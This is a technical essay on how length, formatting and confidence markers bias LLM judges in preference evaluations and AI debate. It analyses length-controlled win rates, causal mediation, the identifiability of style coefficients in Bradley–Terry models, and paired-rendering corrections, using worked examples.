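Researchers who train chatbots still routinely report length-controlled win rates. *SP^2DPO* (2026) and *AdaDPO* (2026) both give them alongside the raw rates. *AdaDPO* proposes a variant of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The variant had the higher controlled win rate in 13 of 16 settings. It also had a larger margin between controlled and raw win rates in 14 of the 16, which *AdaDPO* interprets as a sign that the model exploits length less.

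A positive margin does not show that a model's rivals were exploiting length. If the judge favors longer answers, the formula gives a positive margin to any model that writes less than the baseline, so the margin depends largely on how brief the answers are. Better evidence is that the new variant's answers were shorter in 12 of the 16 settings while its controlled win rate tended to be higher.

Arena-Hard-v2, another benchmark with a model judge, has a built-in length control closer to Arena's, using a length feature in a Bradley–Terry regression. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses it to compare ways of limiting length during training. The control changes only how the judge's decisions are aggregated, leaving the answers and the decisions the same. Applying it to old data, including old debates, therefore takes little compute, but any content the judge overlooked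 because of length stays overlooked.

One complaint is that length can still affect the controlled score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a version of Llama 3 8B trained to obey length limits. Changing only the limits moved its controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. The paper argues that many questions have no natural answer length, so it would be better to state a length and test whether the model keeps to it.

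Another complaint is that the correction penalises long answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences did unexpectedly poorly on AlpacaEval 2, and attributes this to the correction penalising its answers, which were about 200 characters longer than those of the model it was compared with. That may be right, but if the extra characters were padding, the correction was working as designed. The win rates alone can't show whether they were padding. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits the win rate into a part that depends on length and a part that doesn't.

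The choice of length control can also change which model ranks higher. Ayyagari applied two controls to newer models. One kept only the prompts on which a model's answer was within 25% of the baseline's length, and the other was a logistic adjustment evaluated at zero length difference. In the raw win rates, all three judges placed Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter. Two judges reversed that order on the length-matched prompts, and overall the result depended on both the judge and the method. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ranked above Gemini 2.5 Flash on the matched prompts but below it under the logistic adjustment (85.4% versus 86.3%).

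Other results held under both controls. All three judges preferred Qwen3-Next-80B to the larger Qwen3-235B under the raw score and each control, even though Qwen3-Next-80B wrote longer answers. Matching uses only verdicts that the judge actually gave on answers of similar length and discards the rest, so agreement between matching and regression is a useful check.

All of these scores control only for length. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five model judges and found that the largest bias measured was a preference for style, mostly for Markdown over plain prose. This bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 depending on the judge, while position bias never exceeded 0.04. A length-controlled win rate makes no correction when two answers are equally long but formatted differently.

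## Which features count as presentation

A regression can control for the number of quotations as easily as for bold type, and if quotations help debaters win, it will remove that advantage from their scores. The analyst therefore has to decide beforehand which features are presentation and which belong to the argument. Arena and AlpacaEval both control for length, but their developers describe length in different causal terms, and the choice of term matters in a debate.

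### Length as a confounder or a mediator

A simple causal diagram of a debate has four variables and two paths:

- correct side → content → verdict
- correct side → content → length → verdict

Each arrow means that one thing influences the next. The side a debater defends affects what they can say, because there is usually more evidence for a true answer. Content affects the verdict directly when the judge follows the argument, and indirectly through length, because more points take more words and the judge may like long arguments.

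Length is a mediator here, meaning a variable on the path from a cause (the argument's content) to its effect (the verdict). A confounder comes before the cause and influences both the cause and the effect. If the organisers gave the two debaters different word limits, the limit would confound the effect of content on the verdict, because a higher limit allows both more evidence and the extra words that sway the judge. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) compares six candidate definitions from statistics and epidemiology. All six cover only variables that precede the cause, so an argument's length cannot confound the effect of its own content under any of them.

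Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang nevertheless call length a confounder in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Arena's version of the LMSYS post on style control. They add that the definition is "to some extent up to our interpretation". They treat length as an outside influence that happened to differ between the answers and is unrelated to what the models can do. On that assumption, controlling for length reveals a model's whole effect on the voters. But a model writes its own answers, so their length depends partly on which model wrote them.

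Dubois and colleagues class length among "undesirable mediators", although they also call it a "confounder". On this reading, the model produces the length, and any influence that passes through length is assumed to be worthless. That assumption is the analyst's judgement and cannot be tested with the votes.

The two readings aim at different quantities. The total effect of a cause is the change in the outcome when the cause changes and everything else follows naturally. The controlled direct effect is the change when the cause changes but the mediator stays at a chosen value. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which themselves cause clots, so its total effect on clots could be small even if its direct effect is harmful. In symbols, the average controlled direct effect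 is

CDE(z) = E(Y with x and z) − E(Y with x* and z)

In a debate, x means defending the correct side and x* means defending the wrong one. The common length is z, and Y is the verdict in log-odds. Suppose the correct side's content adds 0.5 to Y when the judge follows it, and presenting that content takes 100 extra words, which add another 0.3. The total effect of defending the correct side is then 0.8, and the controlled direct effect is 0.5.

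Even when two arguments are equally long, their length can matter. Neither side can present a proof in 30 words, so being right may bring no advantage at that length even if it brings a large one at 300 words. The formulas used by Arena and AlpacaEval cannot capture this effect, because their length terms are zero whenever the two lengths are equal.

### How controlling for length removes merit

Subtracting the 0.3 is right if the judge was rewarding length alone. But the regression has no variable for evidence, so it can't separate the effect of length from that of content.

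Controlling for length can remove a real advantage even when the judge has no preference for length. Suppose the correct side offers two more pieces of evidence than the wrong side, each taking 50 words and adding 0.2 to its log-odds of winning, and its other points add another 0.2. Its log-odds are then 0.6, a 65% chance of winning. If evidence is the only reason that arguments differ in length, the regression will assign 0.004 to each word. At equal length it will predict log-odds of 0.2, or 55%, which removes two-thirds of the correct side's lead.

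Epidemiologists call this overadjustment. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, note that adjusting for a consequence of a mediator partly blocks the path through that mediator. In the example, evidence is the mediator and length is its consequence. They also show that the error can bias an estimate in either direction. In their simulated data, more education raises women's risk of breast cancer by only 2 percentage points overall, because education also lowers the risk by reducing smoking. Adjusting for smoking removes that offsetting effect, and the estimate rises to 13 points. Likewise, if the wrong side needs more words to explain away awkward facts, and those words persuade the judge, a length control will exaggerate the correct side's advantage. Adjustment is not an error if the analyst wants the direct effect. For a debate, that depends on whether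 the part of the effect that operates through length should count.

### Desirability and information mass

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* tries to explain what judges reward when they prefer long answers. It treats the quality a judge sees in an answer as the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition it does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it depends on length. The paper measures it as conditional entropy, which is roughly how much the answer contains that the instruction did not already determine.

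To test the first part, the researchers had GPT-4 answer AlpacaEval's instructions under prompts that changed desirability while keeping the measured entropy about the same. A GPT-4 model from November 2023 then compared these answers with GPT-4's ordinary ones. Biased, contradictory, illogical, rambling and toxic answers all won much less than half of their comparisons, while answers written to be relevant or logical won more than half. Pasting an ordinary answer three times over tripled its length without adding information, and the result lost more often than it won. The judge was evidently not choosing answers by length alone.

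For the second part, the researchers asked for concise or detailed answers and found that win rates rose with entropy. They also had GPT-4 write answers in five length ranges and compared each set with GPT-4's ordinary answers.

| Length band (words) | Average words | Entropy | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
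| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

Word count grows sixfold from the shortest band to the longest, while entropy grows by only a quarter. The raw win rate peaks before the longest band, and the paper attributes the decline after the peak to a loss of desirability, such as weaker consistency.

If the account is right, much of the "length bias" was a preference for fuller answers, and controlling for length removes some of the credit for information along with the credit for padding. The experiments show that both parts matter, but the account assumes that they add together. A more serious problem for debates is that entropy does not depend on truth, so a debater who invents a detailed alibi adds information mass just as an honest one does by citing the record.

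### Comparing answers of matched length

The same paper proposes AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that replaces the single baseline answer with five, one from each length band. The judge compares a 500-word answer, for example, with the baseline from the 400–600 word band. The two answers are already similar in length, so the method needs no regression to control for it.

In one example, the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred a redundant answer of nearly 600 words to the much shorter standard baseline, while people preferred the baseline. When the baseline was of similar length, GPT-4 and the people agreed.

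In a larger test, 25 people who work with language models judged GPT-4's answers under three prompts. The "enhanced" prompt asked for detail, relevance and logic together. The win rates were, in per cent:

| Answers | Standard baseline: people | Standard: judge, raw | Standard: judge, length-controlled | Matched baseline: people | Matched: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
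| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Enhanced | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

On matched answers, the judge's result was within about one point of the human result. The paper also concludes that the length-controlled rate is unreliable because it misses the human result by as much as 24 points. But this compares a direct effect with a total effect. The length-controlled rate estimates what would happen at equal length, whereas the people saw answers of unequal length and could reward the extra content. The human result on matched answers is the fairer standard, and against it the gaps shrink to between 2 and 10 points. For concise answers by Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 72B, however, the length-controlled rate still overshoots by 18 and 22 points.

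Matching can also show how much of an improvement is due to length. Direct preference optimisation made the answers of three TÜLU 2 models 39% to 45% longer. It raised their win rates by 4.7 to 8.3 points against the standard baseline and by 3.2 to 7.0 points against length-matched ones, so most of the gain remained.

The method controls length only roughly, since answers of 210 and 390 words fall in the same band. As the paper acknowledges, stretching or cutting an answer to fit a band may also change its content. Even when two debaters write 400 words each, one may have needed all 400 and the other only 100.

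### The same-content test

A feature is presentation if a writer can change it without changing any claim, inference or piece of evidence. This test is a better way to separate presentation from argument than word count. To apply it, a reader can list the claims, inferences and evidence in both versions and check that the lists match.

Xu and colleagues assembled answers from a bank of true and false statements, then presented the statements either tersely or with authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. Among pairs with equal content, GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated answer every time, and it also preferred Markdown to plain text every time. Obvious filler counted against an answer. A single coefficient for length would therefore combine the opposite effects of authoritative-sounding clauses and obvious filler.

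Many rewrites that researchers use to study style would fail the test. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) pairs a short sentence on the benefits of exercise with a "verbose" version, which adds that the exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day and that it lowers cortisol. A judge might reasonably reward these new claims. The paper's example of list formatting does pass, because it numbers three benefits already in the sentence.

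When Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, told a model to change one attribute of a text and nothing else, it also corrected typos and altered other features. They therefore have the model rewrite the text a second time to restore the original attribute, and compare the two rewrites, which should share the same side effects. This works only if the side effects are alike in both directions. For length they probably aren't, because lengthening a text tends to add claims and shortening it tends to remove them.

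The test also explains why a leaderboard's style coefficient is hard to interpret. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) separates the effect of one feature alone from its "natural" effect, which includes the effect of the text that usually accompanies the feature. The coefficient for lists is closer to the natural effect, because writers tend to use lists when they have several points to make.

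Some researchers instead use human ratings as the standard. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial that uses simulated data about writing polite requests, notes that reasons and other supportive phrases make a request both longer and more appropriate. It counts model judges' preference for length as bias only where it exceeds people's. This standard is too lenient for debates, because people like presentation too. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models, which score answers during training, disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs that differed in list formatting, which is still presentation even if people like it.

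### Sorting the features

The test gives these results for features that are common in debates.

| Feature | Does the content survive a change? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Yes | Model out |
| Headings that only label | Yes | Model out |
| Verbatim repetition | Yes | Model out |
| The numerals beside proof steps | Yes | Model out |
| The proof steps themselves | No | Keep |
| An extra quotation | No, unless it duplicates another | Keep |
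| Jargon | Sometimes | Depends on the question |
| A worked example | Sometimes | Depends on the question |

"Model out" means that the feature is a legitimate style covariate if the analyst can measure it separately from content, which is often difficult. Software can easily count numbered items, but the count also rises with the number of steps in a proof, so it is safer to record only whether the steps are numbered. Padding also needs its own measure, because total length includes the evidence. Headings qualify only when they label a section ("Background") rather than assert something ("The witness lied"). Repetition qualifies too, except when a debater adds that the opponent never answered the point, which is a new claim.

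Whether jargon counts as presentation depends on the question being debated. Replacing "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack" changes nothing in most debates, but replacing "manslaughter" with "killing" removes a claim about intent, which may be the whole dispute. Hedges raise a similar problem, since adding or removing "probably" changes what the writer asserts.

A worked example can be decisive or merely helpful. The number 9 disproves the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime. Showing that a formula holds for 3 doesn't prove that it holds for all whole numbers, though it may help the judge understand the formula. A single coefficient for "contains an example" would be wrong in both debates. Length also belongs in this group, and Xu and colleagues found benchmarks on which longer answers really were better.

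### Clarity as an aid to the judge

The test seems to wrongly count clarity as presentation. Numbering the steps of a proof leaves its content unchanged, but it lets a judge check one step at a time. Debate is meant for judges who know less than the debaters, and such a judge may be unable to follow the same proof in a single dense paragraph. If judges need clear layout to recognize the correct argument, correcting for layout could make their verdicts less accurate.

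Pearl describes a treatment that works only with aspirin, which the patient takes only when under treatment. If the patient takes no aspirin, the treatment appears useless. Similarly, a sound argument may have no advantage over a flawed one when both are too muddled to follow. The effect of being right then depends on clarity, so no single number describes it.

The best reply is that clarity should help the judge tell good arguments from bad ones, but should not raise a score by itself. Suppose a sound proof raises a debater's log-odds of winning by 0.4 when muddled and 1.0 when clear. A flawed proof lowers them by 0.4 when muddled and 1.0 when clear, because clear steps expose the flaw. If sound and flawed proofs are equally often clear, these effects cancel, so the style coefficient for clear layout is zero and nothing is subtracted. If the judge also adds 0.3 for any clearly laid out argument,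 right or wrong, the coefficient is 0.3. Subtracting it removes the bonus but keeps the judge's improved ability to tell the proofs apart.

The reply depends on that even split. If honest debaters write more clearly because the truth is easier to explain, the coefficient will be positive even for a judge who doesn't reward neatness, and the correction will remove credit the honest side earned. No correction can recover what a judge failed to understand in a muddled argument.

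## Whether comparisons alone can separate quality from style

Once an analyst has decided that a feature counts as presentation, the regression still has to estimate how much the judge rewards it. In July 2026 Xu and colleagues showed that, for a fixed set of texts, the verdicts contain no information about this. The size of the reward is not identified, meaning that even unlimited verdicts on those texts would not determine it uniquely. More verdicts make an estimate less noisy, but they can't distinguish between two values that predict exactly the same verdicts.

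### Two explanations for the same verdicts

Suppose each text i has its own quality θᵢ, which may be any number, and a fixed style value xᵢ, such as 1 for an elaborate text and 0 for a terse one. The judge adds c to the log-odds for each unit of style and κ for whichever text comes first. The log-odds that text a, shown first, beats text b are then

θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ

Now add δ times its style value to each text's quality, and lower the style coefficient by δ. The log-odds become

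(θ_a + δx_a) − (θ_b + δx_b) + (c − δ)(x_a − x_b) + κ = θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ

The δ terms cancel, so both sets of values give the same probability for every comparison. This is true for any δ, no matter which pairs the judge sees or how often.

Comparisons identify each text's apparent quality, θ + cx, up to a constant shared by all texts. They also identify κ, the effect of coming first. If a has an apparent advantage of d over b, a's log-odds of winning are d + κ when a comes first, and b's are −d + κ when b comes first. These two log-odds sum to 2κ.

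Take three arguments with true qualities 0, 0.5 and 1. The first and third are elaborate, the second is terse, and the judge's style coefficient is 0.6. Their apparent qualities are 0.6, 0.5 and 1.6. An analyst who sees only the verdicts could explain them in any of these ways:

| Assumed c | Quality of argument 1 | Quality of argument 2 | Quality of argument 3 | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
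| 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3, 1, 2 |
| 0.6 (true) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 2 | −1.4 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 2, 3, 1 |

Leaving position aside, argument 1 beats argument 2 in 52.5% of comparisons in every row. When c = 0, it wins because it is better, and when c = 0.6, it wins because the judge is biased toward elaboration. Argument 3 is one unit better than argument 1 in every row because the two have the same style value. Comparisons can therefore show which of two equally elaborate texts is better, and the ambiguity affects only comparisons between texts that differ in style.

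In the regression, the same problem appears as a redundant column, because the style column is a weighted sum of the columns for the individual texts, with the style values as weights. Xu and colleagues' pools of 30 texts gave regressions with 32 columns, of which only 30 were independent. One redundancy arises because an analyst can add a constant to every quality, and the other because quality can be traded against style. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) gives the general requirement that, after one competitor's strength is fixed at zero, no remaining column may be a weighted sum of the others. Xu and colleagues say their theorem would not surprise a psychometrician, but they object that people who correct model judges report the style coefficient as if they had measured it.

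### Why leaderboards partly escape

A chatbot leaderboard can estimate a length coefficient because it assigns each model a single strength score across all prompts, while the difference in length between two models' responses changes from prompt to prompt.

Dong, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates*, work out when comparisons alone can separate a covariate's effect from a competitor's strength. If a covariate never changes for a given competitor, its effect is absorbed into that competitor's strength, so including it cannot improve the fit. A covariate that varies between contests can have its own coefficient, even if each pair of competitors meets under only one condition.

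Their illustration has three competitors, A, B and C. Suppose A's answers are one unit longer than B's when those two meet, B's are one unit longer than C's, and C's are one unit longer than A's. The log-odds are 0.4 that A beats B, 0.3 that B beats C and 0.2 that C beats A. Added up over the three pairings, the differences in strength must cancel to zero, but the length differences total 3. The log-odds total of 0.9 must therefore come from style, so γ = 0.9/3 = 0.3. If each model always wrote answers of one fixed length, the length differences would also add up to zero, and γ could not be calculated this way.

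This solution assumes that all of a model's answers are equally good, apart from noise unrelated to length. But a model may write more on prompts where its answers are better. If its advantage in quality rises by 0.2 for each extra unit of length, and the judge's true reward for length is 0.3 per unit, the regression will estimate that reward as 0.5. The step-by-step explanations that Li and colleagues mention as a limitation would have this effect. In 2025, Arena gave the same caution about its sentiment analysis, because a positive tone may accompany a better answer.

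An analyst could avoid the assumption by estimating a separate quality for every answer, but then, as with the three arguments, the verdicts would not constrain c. The leaderboard's coefficient is definite because the calculation leaves out differences in quality among answers from the same model.

### Debates between copies of one model

When copies of one model argue both sides, the strengths that helped the leaderboard cancel. Let T be +1 if the left-hand debater defends the true answer and −1 if it defends the false one, and let τ be the advantage that truth gives in log-odds. With z for the difference in length and κ for position, the log-odds that the left-hand debater wins are

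(β − β) + τT + γz + κ = τT + γz + κ

With ground-truth labels, the regression can include T and estimate γ by comparing debates in which the true side appears in the same position but the lengths differ. Without labels, T has to be left out. The position term κ cannot absorb the effect of T if the organisers place the true side at random, but the length term can if true and false arguments tend to differ in length.

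Let μ be the true side's average length score, which is positive if true arguments tend to be longer, and let s be the standard deviation around that average. For modest effects, the regression without labels returns approximately

γ̂ ≈ γ + τμ / (μ² + s²)

Suppose a judge ignores length and gives the true side log-odds of 0.4, or a 60% chance, in every debate. Suppose also that true arguments have an average length score of 0.1, which corresponds to 110 words against 90, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An analyst who fits the judge's probabilities will find a length coefficient of about 0.4 × 0.1 / 0.02, or 2, which wrongly suggests that the judge strongly prefers longer arguments.

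Subtracting this supposed preference halves the true side's average lead, from 0.4 to 0.2. It also turns a right verdict into a wrong one whenever the true side's length score exceeds 0.2, which happens in about 16% of debates if the scores follow a bell curve.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If false arguments are longer by the same amount and the judge rewards length with a coefficient of 2, the effect of length roughly cancels the effect of truth. The regression then shows no length bias, so the analyst leaves a real bias uncorrected.

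Giving each debate its own difference in quality, d, avoids assumptions about true and false arguments but leaves the coefficient on z undetermined. A quality difference of d + δz with a coefficient of γ − δ fits each verdict as well as d with γ. The data can separate quality from style only if the analyst restricts how quality can vary, usually by assuming that it does not vary with length.

Debaters have habits that depend on the side they defend. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when given the wrong answer. A judge should reject a concession for what it admits, but if concessions are also shorter, the regression will attribute part of the rejection to length. Khan and colleagues also found much higher accuracy when debaters could present only quotations from the story than when they could add their own arguments, so quotations favoured the true side. The regression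 could attribute some of that advantage to any surface feature that accompanies good quotations.

The same team encountered this problem while developing its debaters. Having a model criticise and then revise an argument raised the win rate but often made the argument much longer, so the researchers could not tell whether the revised arguments were stronger or the judge preferred their length. They then told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words and found that ratings rose with the target. Setting the length stops debaters from writing more when they have the better case, but it does not hold content constant, since 300 words leave room for more evidence than 100.

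An experimenter can also assign style without regard to truth, as Liu and colleagues did in their study of human judges. They generated debates about detective stories and applied four kinds of rhetorical manipulation, half the time to the debater accusing the real culprit and half the time to the opponent. Their regression has one style predictor, which is +1 when the manipulation is applied to the first speaker, −1 when it is applied to the second, and 0 when it is applied to neither. Because each side receives the manipulation equally often, the estimated effect of style does not include the advantage of being right.

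The pooled estimate, a shift of 8.6 percentage points, does not measure the effect of style alone. The verbose version of an argument included an additional supporting reason, so its content differed too. The team also regenerated any manipulated debate that had not moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction, or that had moved any judge in the opposite direction. The estimate therefore describes manipulations selected for their effect on judges. Separate estimates for the four kinds of manipulation ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 percentage points, and none was statistically significant.

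### Correcting one verdict

Suppose a regression gives γ = 2, and a judge then reads a debate in which one side wrote 150 words and the other 100. The normalised length difference is (150 − 100)/(150 + 100) = 0.2, so the correction subtracts 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 from the longer side's log-odds.

| Judge's probability for the longer side | Log-odds | After subtracting 0.4 | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
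| 0.62 | 0.490 | 0.090 | 0.52 |
| 0.58 | 0.323 | −0.077 | 0.48 |

At these lengths, the correction reverses any verdict that gave the longer side between 50% and 60%. A 58% verdict for the longer side becomes a narrow win for the shorter side, while a 62% verdict becomes a near tie that still favors the longer side.

With γ = 1, the adjusted probabilities would be 0.57 and 0.53, and the longer side would win both debates. The second verdict reverses once γ exceeds about 1.6, so using an estimate of 2 when the true value is 1 would change which answer the user receives. The judge who ignored length in the earlier example would also have produced an estimate of 2, even though that judge's verdicts need no correction.

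### Paired rendering

Xu and colleagues' remedy is to write the same content in two styles and have the judge compare the versions. Both versions have the same quality θ, so the quality terms cancel. If the elaborate version has x = 1 and the terse one x = 0, the log-odds that the version shown first wins are c + κ when it is the elaborate one and −c + κ when it is the terse one.

Suppose the elaborate version wins 75% of comparisons when it comes first, and the terse version wins 40% when it comes first. The log-odds are 1.099 and −0.405. Half their difference gives c = 0.752, and half their sum gives κ = 0.347. The calculation requires no ground-truth labels because the analyst knows the two versions are equally good and doesn't need to know how good they are.

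In the experiment, each content was a list of six statements, written in a terse version and a version that added empty, authoritative-sounding clauses. Four open-weight models judged every pair of texts in both orders. Xu and colleagues analysed the same verdicts twice, first giving each text its own quality, then giving both versions of each content the same quality.

They used a profile likelihood to measure how much information the verdicts contained about c. This method fixes c at each of a range of values, refits everything else as well as possible, and calculates how probable the observed verdicts are. The results show whether some values of c fit better than others. The unit is the nat, a difference of one in the natural logarithm of the probability. A value of c that fits one nat better than another makes the observed verdicts about 2.7 times as probable.

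| Contents, each in two versions | Separate qualities (nats) | Shared qualities (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0000 | 10.8 |
| 15 | 0.0000 | 30.8 |
| 25 | 0.0000 | 75.3 |
| 40 | 0.0000 | 172.7 |

The figures are the range of the profile log-likelihood as c moves from one below its estimate to one above it. With separate qualities, the range was zero in all 48 pools, even though the largest pools had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. With shared qualities, the range was 10.8 nats even in the smallest pools, which means the verdicts are about 49,000 times as likely under the best value of c as under the worst value in that interval.

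The zeros follow from the proof, so they confirm the calculation but are not evidence about the judges. An earlier version of the test seemed to show that the data were informative even with separate qualities, because it changed c without refitting the qualities to offset the change.

The comparison assumes that both texts have the same quality, which the experimenter can ensure by controlling how they are written. Xu and colleagues could do this because they assembled their texts from parts. Debate arguments are continuous prose, so someone, probably another model, would have to rewrite them. If the elaborate rewrite also improves the content by an amount η, the comparison measures c + η, which again mixes quality with style, though to a smaller degree.

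Reber and colleagues rewrite each text twice, which can reveal unintended changes. For example, a negative text made positive and then negative again should receive about the same score as the original. In their test with a reward model it did not, which showed that the rewriting had altered something else. Their comparison of the two rewrites also assumes that such side effects add the same amount to the score whatever the style.

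Reber and colleagues also distinguish between the effect of removing a feature from texts that have it and the effect of adding it to texts that lack it, which can differ. To correct a verdict on a wordy argument, an analyst needs the effect of removal, because the question is how that argument would have fared had it been plainer.

Debates raise a further problem because debaters reply to what their opponents wrote. Liu and colleagues regenerated the manipulated side's speeches and kept the opponent's unchanged. This isolates the effect on the judge, but the opponent's replies may still answer the earlier wording. Rewriting only the final speeches would avoid this.

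The resulting coefficient is specific to one judge. In length tests by Soumik, three judges preferred expanded answers while a Claude model preferred concise ones, and the fifteen judges that Xu and colleagues tested also varied widely.

### What the prior decides

Software returns a coefficient even when the data contain no information about it. Arena says its general regression penalizes large coefficients, partly "to ensure that the solution is unique". But a unique solution is not necessarily identified by the data. When many solutions fit the verdicts equally well, the penalty selects the one with the smallest coefficients, and a different penalty would select another.

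In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before anyone sees the data. Xu and colleagues use a prior that pulls every quality and every style coefficient toward zero. For N texts with apparent qualities φ, their estimate works out as

ĉ = λN·Cov(φ, x) / (λN·Var(x) + 1/τ_c²)

Here λ sets how strongly the prior pulls the qualities toward zero, and τ_c is the width of the prior on c. If the prior on c is very wide, the formula reduces to Cov(φ, x)/Var(x), the slope of the line fitted to apparent quality against style. The method attributes this whole trend to the judge's taste, so it assumes that true quality has no trend with style.

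For the three arguments, the slope is exactly 0.6. This is the true coefficient, because the elaborate and terse arguments in that example have the same average quality. Now suppose that style does not affect the judge and the true qualities are 0.6, 0.5 and 1.6. The verdicts are the same, so the method again returns 0.6, but now it wrongly ranks argument 2 above argument 1.

A narrower prior on c makes the correction smaller because it builds in a stronger assumption that the trend reflects real quality. The smaller correction is not evidence that the judge is less biased. Estimating the width of the prior from the data does not help, since the model fits the verdicts equally well at every value of c. Paired rendering makes the verdicts informative about c, although a strong prior on the qualities can still distort the estimate. With 40 contents, the estimate differed from the prior-free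 value by 0.09 under the weakest such prior and by 0.66 under the strongest.

Fan, Hou and Yu (2022) make the same assumption explicitly in *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates*. They give each competitor an intrinsic score plus a part that its fixed features explain, and require the intrinsic scores to be uncorrelated with those features. This requirement gives a single answer by definition. It is a sensible way to describe how much of a basketball team's record its shooting accounts for, but it does not show that elaborate arguments are no better than terse ones.

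Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking*, assume instead that only a few of many possible covariates matter. Their method works for horse races, where conditions change from race to race. It would not help with a style measure that stays fixed for each text, because it requires the covariates to vary in ways that the competitors' strengths cannot explain.

Assuming that quality is unrelated to style does more harm the more strongly the two are related. Without correction, each unit of style adds an error of c to a text's score. If true quality rises by b per unit of style, the correction subtracts about c + b per unit and leaves an error of about −b. By this measure, the correction improves the scores when b is smaller than c and makes them worse when b is larger.

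In simulations, Xu and colleagues raised the correlation between quality and style until the correction recovered fewer of the best texts than no correction did. This happened at a correlation of 0.50 in the baseline simulation. They then changed one setting at a time.

| Setting | Values tried | Correlation at which correction starts to hurt |
|---|---|---|
| True style coefficient | 0.5, 1, 2, 3 | 0.22, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 |
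| Number of texts | 15, 30, 60 | 0.22, 0.50, 0.52 |
| Spread of true quality | 0.6, 1.2, 2.5 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.42 |
| Strength of prior on quality | 0.2, 1, 5 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.46 |
| Strength of prior on style | 0.01, 0.1, 1 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.51 |

When a judge is strongly biased, there is more bias to correct, so the correction can still help at a higher correlation. When the bias was weak or the pool was small, a correlation of 0.22 was enough for the correction to do more harm than good. Xu and colleagues warn against using any of these figures as a threshold for a new task. The figures are even less suited to debates, because the simulations measured how well a method picks the best few texts from a pool, while a debate has only two arguments, one of which defends the true answer.

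Without labels, true quality is unknown, so an analyst also cannot calculate its correlation with style or length. On real data, Xu and colleagues' corrections improved agreement with the reference judgments on LLMBar, where attractive answers are often the worse ones, but reduced it on SummEval and Nectar, where longer texts tended to be better.

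## Confidence, hedging and tone as covariates

Arguments also differ in how sure they sound. Linguists call words such as "might" and "perhaps" hedges and words such as "clearly" and "certainly" boosters, and both are epistemic markers. A judge that trusts confident wording will favour arguments that overstate their certainty, much as a judge that prefers length will favour padded ones. But hedges don't cleanly pass the same-content test, because changing a hedge can change the claim, so correcting for them can remove information the judge should use.

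### Measuring expressed confidence

The simplest way to measure hedging and confidence is to count words from a list. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, counted 1.5 hedges and 1.9 boosters per 1,000 words in 504 machine-learning papers. Anyone can check such a count, but it ignores context. "It is not certain" contains a booster but expresses doubt, and a hedge word need not signal uncertainty, as Katerenchuk and Levitan (2024) note in *You should probably read this*. A debater who quotes an opponent's "clearly" to attack it gets the same count as one who means it, and a verified quote from a hesitant witness adds hedges to a confident argument. Software can skip quoted text and words that follow "not", but it will still misread some sentences.

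A trained classifier takes the whole sentence as input. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers built on BERT, an older language model, with sentences whose certainty had been deliberately changed. Almost all the scores were high, which left little room to distinguish moderate from strong certainty. Classifiers also do worse on unfamiliar text. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one classifier had a mean squared error of 0.83 on the kind of data it was trained on and between 1.56 and 2.31 on four other datasets.

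Researchers now often ask a second language model to rate a text's assertiveness. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash score it from 0 to 1, with examples that put "probably" at about 0.69 and "about even" at about 0.51. The scores correlated with human ratings at 0.88 on short factual answers, but at only 0.63 on longer texts, which are closer to debate speeches. The scores also depend heavily on the prompt. Theirs gives "not enough information" the maximum score, so a debater who said flatly that the evidence was inconclusive would count as fully confident.

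The rating model may also share the judge's bias. If it associates hesitancy with weak reasoning, it may rate a weak argument as more hesitant than it is, and controlling for hesitancy then removes some of the effect of argument quality. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini marked 40% of answers to moral dilemmas as giving no verdict, compared with 15% to 19% for human raters, probably because it misclassified hedged advice as abstention.

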